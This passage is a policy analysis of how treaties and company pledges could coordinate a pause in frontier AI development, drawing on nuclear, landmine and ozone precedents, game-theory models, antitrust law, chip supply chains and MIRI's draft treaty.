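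The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs in return for a promise to negotiate about disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. The treaty has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

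India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel has not admitted it. North Korea joined, worked on a bomb in secret, withdrew in 2003 and tested one in 2006. Iraq and Libya also ran secret programmes as members, but neither built a weapon. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

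The treaty did not cause the whole difference. A country was more likely to join if it gave up little by doing so, or if a superpower offered to protect it or threatened it with sanctions. Many members had never wanted a bomb. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the 1970s and Taiwan in 1988, both under heavy American pressure that might have been enough without a treaty. This is the selection effect again, and it makes any treaty look more effective than it is. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

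A treaty of this kind slows the spread of a technology to new countries without slowing the leaders. For AI, that would mean keeping others from reaching the frontier while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept advancing it. It would do nothing to prevent accidents at those companies, though fewer competitors might give them more time for precautions.

A single failure could also be more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons. The world has lived with four extra nuclear powers for years because each has good reasons not to start a nuclear war, but an AI developer might cause a catastrophe without intending to. If Anyone Builds It therefore treats one superintelligence built outside a treaty as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, and by that standard an AI treaty with the same record as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed four times.

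### The landmine treaty

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. The campaigners behind it went ahead without the largest military powers. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by wars fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although the end of several wars and the clearing of old minefields account for part of that. Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The legal trade in these mines nearly disappeared, and the United States hardly used them for two decades. It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused, since the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

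Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reversed some of these gains. Russian forces laid mines on a huge scale, and by 2024 yearly casualties worldwide were back above 6,000. That November the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. The first three had left by the end of the year, and the other two by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, though under the treaty's terms a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

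The five countries that left the mine ban treaty kept their promise until they no longer felt safe. Portugal and New Zealand could easily stay in because they had no reason to mine a border. An AI agreement could likewise first lose the members that compete most closely with whoever stayed out, and those are the members whose restraint delays frontier AI development. The five left openly, with the six months' notice that the treaty requires, but six months would be most of America's present lead over China in AI.

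### When a single outsider is enough

Some of these problems tolerate outsiders much better than others. Barrett divides the goods that countries might provide for the whole world into three kinds, according to how individual contributions combine. If country i contributes an amount qᵢ, then the world gets

- the sum of all the qᵢ when every contribution counts, as with cuts in greenhouse gases;
- the smallest qᵢ when the result depends on the "weakest link", as with wiping out a disease;
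- the largest qᵢ when one country's "best shot" is enough, as with inventing a vaccine.

Europe's emissions cuts still help if America stays out of a climate treaty, whereas smallpox survives if even one country lets it circulate, however well the others have vaccinated.

As with eradicating a disease, a single holdout can defeat an effort to delay AI, because the delay lasts only until the fastest party outside the pause reaches the frontier, as with developers A, B and C. But this applies only to parties able to reach the frontier. A country without chips or researchers can stay out of an AI treaty without shortening the delay, whereas the smallpox campaign needed every country where the virus was circulating.

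The weakest links also differ in wealth. The last countries with smallpox were poor and wanted to be rid of it, and about $100 million of foreign aid was enough to complete the eradication, which saves $1.35 billion a year. The countries that could defeat an AI pause include the two richest in the world, and nobody could pay them enough to stop if they believed that winning the race was worth trillions.

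Barrett's later book *Why cooperate?* has a chapter on mutual restraint, or agreements on what states should not do. A pause in AI development and a ban on CFCs are both examples, but partial compliance has different effects in each case. Each factory that stops making CFCs leaves more of the ozone layer intact. A laboratory that declines to build a dangerous AI protects nobody if another laboratory builds it the next month.

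Not every harm from AI has this form. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of a paper de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, separates problems that depend mainly on one actor's effort from those that need many actors to contribute, but it doesn't place AI as a whole in either group. Fraud, lost jobs and false information grow with the number of systems in use, so every developer's restraint helps. Some catastrophes might also build up gradually from many such disruptions. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on the subject, describes the other possibility, that harmful decisions by a minority of developers, or perhaps only one, are enough.

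Which description fits a sudden catastrophe depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose that n developers each build a system with the same probability p of causing one, and that their systems fail independently. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With three developers and p at 5%, the total risk is 14%. If one of them stops for good, it falls to 10%, so removing a third of the developers removes about a third of the risk. At such low probabilities, AI risk behaves much like emissions. With p at 75%, the total risk is 98%, and it is still 94% after one developer stops. Two would have to stop to bring it down to 75%, which is still extremely dangerous.

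People who think each system is only slightly dangerous therefore have good reason to value a partial agreement, though they may also see less need for one. Those who expect almost any superintelligence to be fatal, as Yudkowsky does, need an agreement that stops everybody. This reasoning assumes that the systems' risks are independent. If all developers use similar methods, their systems may all be safe or all be dangerous for the same reason, and one outsider would create nearly the whole risk, even with p at 5%.

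### Slower and fewer outsiders

Even if one outsider is enough to cause the harm, it still needs time to develop the means. The formula above leaves out time, which a pause is meant to gain. A pause that left out only C still gained nine months, and a permanent American halt gained 30 months in Gan's main case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left some countries outside, but the next countries to get the bomb took years to do so, and most countries never tried.

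This reply to the weakest-link argument is sound, but how much a delay helps depends on what is done with the time. Rich countries could eliminate smallpox at home and keep it out through vaccination while the rest of the world caught up. There may be no equivalent protection against a superintelligence built abroad, so the months gained must be used to make such a system safe or to bring the remaining outsiders into the agreement.

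Getting every country to join a treaty can take a long time. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years from its first signatures to include every country, even with trade restrictions and payments. The delay did little harm because the countries that joined late were small producers of ozone-depleting chemicals and had added little to the total. By contrast, if an AI agreement left out China, China would start about seven months behind the members.

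## How can an agreement avoid binding some while others stay free?

Negotiators can write an agreement that takes effect only once the rivals its members worry about have joined. They can also let members stop complying if another member breaks the rules, and put those that stay out at a disadvantage.

### Conditions, exits and penalties

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that takes effect only if named others hold back too. Suppose developer A promises to stop for 12 months if B and C do the same. If C refuses, A carries on and reaches the dangerous capability in month 24, as it would have without the promise. A careful developer can therefore offer to hold back without the risk of doing so alone.

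If developer A promises to stop once developer B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has, each can wait for the other forever without breaking its word. They can avoid this deadlock if each instead promises to stop on a set date, provided that the others have made the same promise by then.

For countries, a treaty's entry-into-force rule can delay obligations until enough others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 members, including industrial countries that had emitted at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Russia's ratification met the emissions threshold, so the protocol took effect without the United States. A rule based on the number of members or their combined percentages can be satisfied without a party that matters.

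The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, so none of them is bound before the others. Thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States, China and several others never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Because any named country can keep such a treaty from taking effect, an AI treaty of this kind should name only the parties that could develop frontier AI.

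An entry-into-force rule protects members only until the treaty starts. After that, they need to be able to stop complying if another member stops. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any member suspend its obligations if another's serious breach radically changes everyone's position, as a breach of an AI pause could. Many treaties also let members leave after giving notice, but the notice period can be too long. Suppose A, B and C have all paused, with A three months ahead of B, and B openly resumes. If A has to wait six months to leave, as under the landmine treaty, it ends up three months behind B. Governments can also be slow to use the right to leave. The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014 but didn't leave it until 2019.

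The threat that others will withdraw deters a member that would rather have everybody pause than nobody, but not one that expects to win the race before the others can respond. These rules also don't persuade a party to join if it would rather stay out. To bring it in, members have to change what it stands to gain or lose, as they did under the Montreal Protocol with trade restrictions and payments.

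### Why ten states settle for four

Since nobody can force a state into a treaty, Scott Barrett looked for treaties that states would join and obey out of self-interest. In a simple version of his model, ten states each decide whether to take part. Taking part lowers a state's payoff by 3.5, but each participant raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. With k participants, each participant gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

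| Participants | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A state that acts alone gives up 3.5 to gain 1, so no state acts alone. A group of four holds together because each member has a net gain of 0.5, which it would lose by leaving. If one left, the other three would be giving up more than they gained, so they would stop acting too.

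A fifth member has no such reason to stay. It gets 1.5 if it stays and 4 if it leaves, because the remaining four still gain by continuing and it benefits without contributing. The treaty therefore ends up with four members and achieves 40% of what full participation would.

The ten states could agree that the treaty takes force only when all of them have joined, but this rule works only if the members would really rather give up than continue without a missing state. Each state would then have to choose between 6.5 and nothing. Here, though, if nine join and the tenth refuses, the nine can amend the rule and get 5.5 each by going ahead. The tenth expects them to do so, and gets 9 by staying out.

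Barrett concluded from models like this that treaties attract many members when they achieve little. If taking part cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten states would join, because any departure would make the treaty worthless to the rest. But each state would gain only 0.5.

Penalties can change the result. In any group larger than four, a member that leaves saves 3.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own contribution, so it gains 2.5. If outsiders lost more than that by staying out, all ten states would join. Suppose an outsider loses 0.6 in trade for each member, and the members lose nothing by cutting it off. With four members, the penalty is 2.4, just too low to attract a fifth. If the four pay another state slightly more than 0.1 to join, the penalty rises to 3.0, and the remaining five then join without payment. The Montreal Protocol grew in much the same way.

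### When one refusal is enough

Suppose instead that nobody benefits unless all ten states stop, in which case each gains 10. Each state still loses 3.5 by stopping, so each ends up with 6.5 if all ten stop. A state that leaves avoids that loss but ends the benefit for everyone, including itself, and is left with nothing. Full participation now lasts without penalties, and a rule that requires all ten to join is believable, because nine could achieve nothing without the tenth.

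A single refusal then does far more damage. If one state's cost of stopping is 11 rather than 3.5, it will refuse, and the other nine will lose 6.5 each, or 58.5 in all. They could afford to pay the reluctant state far more than the 1 it needs, but each of them might then pretend to be reluctant too, to get paid.

The agreement can also fail because states doubt that the others will stop. A state that must commit before it knows what the others will do gains on average only if there is at least a 35% chance that all of them stop. If the others act independently, each must be about 89% likely to stop when there are nine of them, but only 59% likely when there are two. A conditional commitment removes the doubt about who will join, but the same calculation applies to the doubt about who will cheat.

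The calculation so far assumes that a state that carries on alone gains nothing. If it would instead win a prize worth W, it compares W with the 6.5 it gets from the treaty. When W is larger than 6.5, the treaty fails unless something makes up the difference. If W is 20, a member will cheat unless the penalty is at least 13.5 or monitoring gives at least a 68% chance of catching it in time to deny it the prize.

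A pause in AI development has features of both versions of the model. One capable outsider can cause the catastrophe that the others paused to avoid, but pausing without that outsider may still gain time. A and B gain nine months even if C refuses. If that is enough for them to pause without C, then C knows its refusal won't stop them, and their threat to abandon the pause is not credible.

How much a government expects to gain from building superintelligence depends on whether it thinks it could control it. Governments that all expected any superintelligence to kill everybody would see nothing to gain, and could keep a treaty with hardly any enforcement. But a government that expects to control superintelligence may see a gain larger than anything a treaty could offer. If even one capable government believes this, the treaty needs penalties or monitoring strong enough to outweigh that gain.

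### Pausing when a test finds danger

A pause can also depend on evidence of danger. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers or outside experts test frontier models for abilities such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already released, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then works out why its model failed and makes it safer. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

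The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
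| Pausing requirement | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor the most promising version in the near term and think the law should eventually require pausing. They doubt that companies would sign a binding contract with each other, and point out that a company could break one and pay the penalty. A leading company might falsely report danger to hold its rivals back, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. They also acknowledge that a single developer outside a voluntary scheme might cause severe harm.

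The delay the scheme produces depends on what counts as a similar model, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. The leader's models will usually fail a test first, because they are the first to become dangerous. Developer C, nine months behind, might then have no similar model to stop working on. If it is allowed to keep training until its own models fail, it can catch up during the pause.

OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra in August 2026, which resembled the first part of this process, but no agreement required Anthropic or Google to do anything about their own similar models.

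The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between countries. Development that used more than a set amount of compute would need strict oversight, including audits of the models and of their developers' security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and its designers think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

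A trigger of this kind reduces the selection effect, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign a conditional treaty and expect never to pause. The dispute then moves to the trigger, since that government might pressure its own institute to pass every model. Agreeing on the tests before anyone knows whose model will fail first would make this harder. The supporter of a pause in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue similarly proposes that America and China agree on a red line that would start a pause and green lines that would end it.

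David Krueger's sequence goes from company leaders to America and China, and then to the world. It is conditional because each party waits for the others. He focuses on America because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating AI.

The effect of his first step depends on whose participation the companies require. If American companies will pause only if Chinese developers do too, nothing stops until the two governments have agreed. The promise would still be useful, because Washington would know that its own companies accept a treaty. If the American companies require only each other to pause, they can stop sooner, but the agreement is partial and Chinese companies can catch up.

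### What the companies have said

OpenAI, then still a small laboratory, promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be an even or better chance that the project would succeed within two years. The rival would not have to stop. The promise would be hard to invoke now, because OpenAI is about level with Anthropic and would have to judge Anthropic both ahead and careful enough.

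OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) raised the possibility of a collective agreement, backed by a new international organisation, to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. This was one of two options for coordination, and OpenAI did not promise to take part.

Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if everyone else were willing, and then described his long-held dream of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July he called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. The leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged, Semafor reported.

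Anthropic made the most explicit pledge on 4 June 2026, about three months after it gave up its commitment to pause alone. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that rival frontier developers verifiably did the same. The pledge also depends on systems for checking compliance, which do not exist yet. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

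The July statement by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", has more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). But the signatories did not promise that their own companies would slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

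Altman has mostly spoken of pacing. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote in September, as reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. OpenAI did not make its commitment conditional on anyone else's, but it did not say what it would stop doing, or when.

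### Is a pledge worth anything if one rival will always refuse?

A company that expects some rival to refuse can promise to pause if everyone else does, get credit for the promise and never have to stop. The timing of Anthropic's pledge raises this suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days before the pledge, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

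The more rivals a pledge depends on, the less a company risks by making it. Suppose an insincere company promises to pause only if five rivals agree to do the same, and each is 70% likely to agree, independently of the rest. The company has only a 17% chance of having to pause or break its word, compared with 70% if it had named just one rival. A pledge that depends only on OpenAI would therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than one that depends on every frontier developer in the world. But the narrower pledge would gain less time, because other developers would carry on.

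A pledge can still be useful if it shows who is refusing. While every company says that competition forces it to continue, nobody can tell which ones would rather stop. Once several companies have promised to stop if the rest do, the others can no longer use that excuse. Governments and customers then know whom to press, and the companies that made the promise will find it harder to refuse a treaty that meets their conditions.

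This works only if the pledge is precise. Anthropic does not name the developers it is waiting for or describe the checks that would satisfy it. OpenAI could make the same pledge, and both could keep developing AI, each saying that the other's restraint was not yet verifiable. If Anthropic named Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Alibaba, set a date and proposed an inspector, each company would have to accept, refuse or visibly avoid answering.

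Even a precise pledge has less effect on a company that doesn't mind being known for refusing it, because identifying the companies that refuse does not in itself penalize them. Alibaba, for example, might give more weight to the Chinese government's views than to anything American companies said about it.

### What competition law allows

Two American companies that agree to stop training new models may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated pause this way, because competitors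 would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

An appeal to safety might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that followed a failed safety test, given the scale of the danger. But a company would first have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm done.

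In Felstead's legal analysis of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the version with the least legal risk binds nobody, because a company that stops under public pressure has made no agreement. A contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Commitments, notification, checks and penalties make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

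Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make their commitments independently and let an auditor report failed tests. They warn that agreements to pause could also breach Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and they advise American developers not to retaliate against those that stay out. Companies that follow this advice give up the penalties that enlarged the group from four to ten in the example above. Governments can impose such penalties by law, so competition law is much less of an obstacle to a treaty than to a private agreement.

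Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that in September 2026 Amodei asked for government help with "legally challenging" kinds of coordination, including "waivers of antitrust restrictions", which he mentioned in a footnote. The law firm thinks a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But under the research promise, the companies would not have agreed to any delay.

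Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad one that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Altman had said in September that companies need not wait for an exemption to start work on safety measures such as outside audits. Those measures are much easier to reconcile with antitrust law than a joint slowdown.

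Antitrust enforcers did not welcome the request for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor Lina Khan said existing law was sufficient. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet with any laboratory that had a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also feared that an exemption would entrench the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

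Both sides have a point, partly because they often mean different kinds of cooperation. Existing law probably allows companies to share information about dangerous behaviour in their models, much as they share warnings about hackers under a 2014 government policy statement. That statement covers technical information about threats and leaves open whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop their products. The fear that a joint limit would protect leading companies from competition is also reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from a limit that also stopped Meta from catching up.

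A less drastic proposal is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue new guidance. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March that they could promise to judge honest safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into their rules on cooperation between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could give firmer protection by creating a safe harbour for defined kinds of safety work.

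Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Such a law would bind Meta and xAI as well as the companies that asked for it, which an exemption could not do. It would also reverse the order of Krueger's first two steps, since American companies could wait for their government to act instead of agreeing among themselves first. But it would not bind Alibaba or Moonshot, so Congress would have to make it conditional on a similar law in China or accept that it might last no longer than the American lead.

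## Which countries and companies would have to be bound?

An American law that China did not match would delay dangerous AI only until the nearest Chinese company caught up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that this would take about six months from the start of an American pause. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Both delays would be longer if followers depend on copying as heavily as Gan assumes.

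Binding the leading American companies might be enough to delay AI development by a few months. But Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a halt that could last for decades. In that time, many more countries could match today's most advanced AI if they could get the chips.

### Who has the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025.

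| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million, so others had nearly two thirds of it. Much of that belongs to companies that rent it out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of all AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

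An agreement that named only today's frontier developers would therefore not cover most of the compute. A new company could hire researchers from the developers that had stopped and rent the chips they no longer needed for training. It could also grow quickly, as OpenAI did when it went from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 17 times as many two years later. Governments would have to bind the owners of large data centres as well as the companies that train models in them.

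About 18% of the compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If the same share holds for the world's total, these countries have about three million H100 equivalents, more than OpenAI was using. This compute is spread across many countries and owners, so no single government could easily turn it over to one developer. But Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral already train large models, and an agreement that stopped American and Chinese developers would give investors a reason to back them.

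### The companies that make the chips

Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than to buy. Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea.

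Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea therefore matter to an agreement even if none of them builds a frontier model, because members can't deny chips to an outsider that one of them still supplies. The Biden administration coordinated its 2022 export controls with the Netherlands and Japan for this reason. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes a newer American coalition on AI supply chains, which began in December 2025 with eleven signatory countries. Japan and South Korea contribute chip manufacturing, and Australia contributes minerals.

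China also controls part of the supply chain. It can restrict exports of rare earths, which go into missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* gives this as the main reason Washington has been cautious about tightening its controls. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as the United States, so a trade fight over chips would hurt both countries, but probably China more.

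### The United States and China first

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, begins as a treaty between the United States and China. The two countries form an Executive Council that governs by unanimous consent, and other countries join later. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster to new technology if fewer governments have to approve rule changes.

The best argument for starting with these two countries is that they have about 82% of the compute and nearly all the developers close to the frontier. Once both have stopped, the others have nobody left to copy. Together they could also put more pressure on a reluctant country than either could alone. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join for security and access to permitted AI, and suggest economic sanctions for those that need more pressure.

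But the agreement then depends on two rivals continuing to agree. Because the council acts unanimously, either could presumably block a ruling that it had cheated. Other members could still impose sanctions on the strength of credible evidence, though few would want to impose them on America or China. Each of the two would comply mainly because the other could resume. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, which is a high price for anyone who thinks the lead is what keeps America safe. (Whether either government would pay it is a separate matter from whether the design would work.)

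### Democracies first

Amodei would start with countries that already trust each other. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to everyone else. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and share the benefits of AI, so that staying out became steadily less attractive. His September plan adds a joint limit on the pace of progress. He would keep the chip controls and wants action against smuggling and distillation, so that China can't use the slowdown to catch up.

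The last step involves China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Amodei welcomed a new hotline that Washington and Beijing can use to report AI incidents to each other.

The coalition could start without China's consent, and the democracies contain the leading developers and almost the whole chip supply chain. If the estimates of diffusion are about right, the coalition could also gain a useful amount of time on its own. ChinaTalk concludes that America would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

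The weakness of Amodei's coalition is that it leaves out China, the country most likely to overtake its members. It also gives China little reason to join. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could escape its trade restrictions by meeting its limits, but Amodei's coalition also sets political conditions, including that members reject AI-powered repression. The Chinese government could stop every training run in the country and still not qualify. China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

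The New Indian Express makes a related objection using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two players race, and their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The newspaper thinks Amodei is planning for that outcome, and points out that in the model it ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. This is a good point about what China would want to do, but chip controls are meant to limit what it can do, so they might still delay it while its government decides.

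Export controls can also be a bargaining tool. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if America would lift or forgo the controls once China agreed to pause. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, which requires keeping the controls. A government that pursues both aims gives China little reason to believe it would gain anything by pausing.

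### A body open to all

Through the United Nations, every country could help write the rules from the start, but the organisation has taken only small steps in this direction. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss how to govern it, but neither can restrict a developer.

The case for broad membership is strongest if a pause has to last for decades, because a country that became able to build frontier AI in 2040 would already be a member. A catastrophe would harm every country, including those with no say in causing it, and a government that helped write the rules has less reason to shelter a company trying to escape them. China might also find a broad body easier to accept than a group led by Washington, since KPBS reports that Xi Jinping has called for a global framework among the countries of the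 Global South.

The main problem with a treaty among all countries is speed, because nearly 200 governments would have to agree on terms that matter most to a handful of them. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to agree on inspections. Enforcement would also depend on the great powers, since the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto binding measures in the UN Security Council.

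A treaty could still admit every country without giving them all control. MIRI's draft would let everyone join but leave the main decisions to the countries with the most AI. The Montreal Protocol covered all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals before it covered every country. Once the countries near the frontier had stopped racing, a broad body could take over recruiting later members. If those countries waited for the broad body, they could keep racing for years while it negotiated.

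### What MIRI's draft would forbid

In 2023, before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on the compute anyone could use to develop an AI system. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles and also covers research, existing chips, and countries that refuse to join.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

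| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Post-training above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Anything above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

(Post-training is further training after pretraining, for instance to improve a model's reasoning.) These limits are low. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the most any member could use, and DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models.

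To enforce the thresholds, members would have to find their existing chips and move every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but could reach the limit on post-training in ten weeks. The rule on cluster size is therefore a good barrier to training a large model from scratch, but a much weaker barrier to improving a model that somebody else has trained.

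Thresholds bind only members, but they would also slow outsiders that learn from the leading developers. Those outsiders could no longer distil new American or Chinese models or see which methods had worked.

The limits on research are meant to keep the thresholds from going out of date. Members could not do or publish work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it takes. MIRI's *Summary* would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, better ways of making them, and methods for training one model across scattered computers, because these would make a hidden project easier. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would remain legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They cite the secrecy America imposed on nuclear research in 1946 as a precedent, and think the rules could be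 enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Members would also stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. The treaty's technical body would monitor the factories that make chips, and members would need its approval to sell or move them. An outsider would then be limited to the chips it already had, could smuggle or could make.

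If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could go through a series of steps:

- ask for an explanation, which another member would have to give within five days;
- demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, if the offender was a member;
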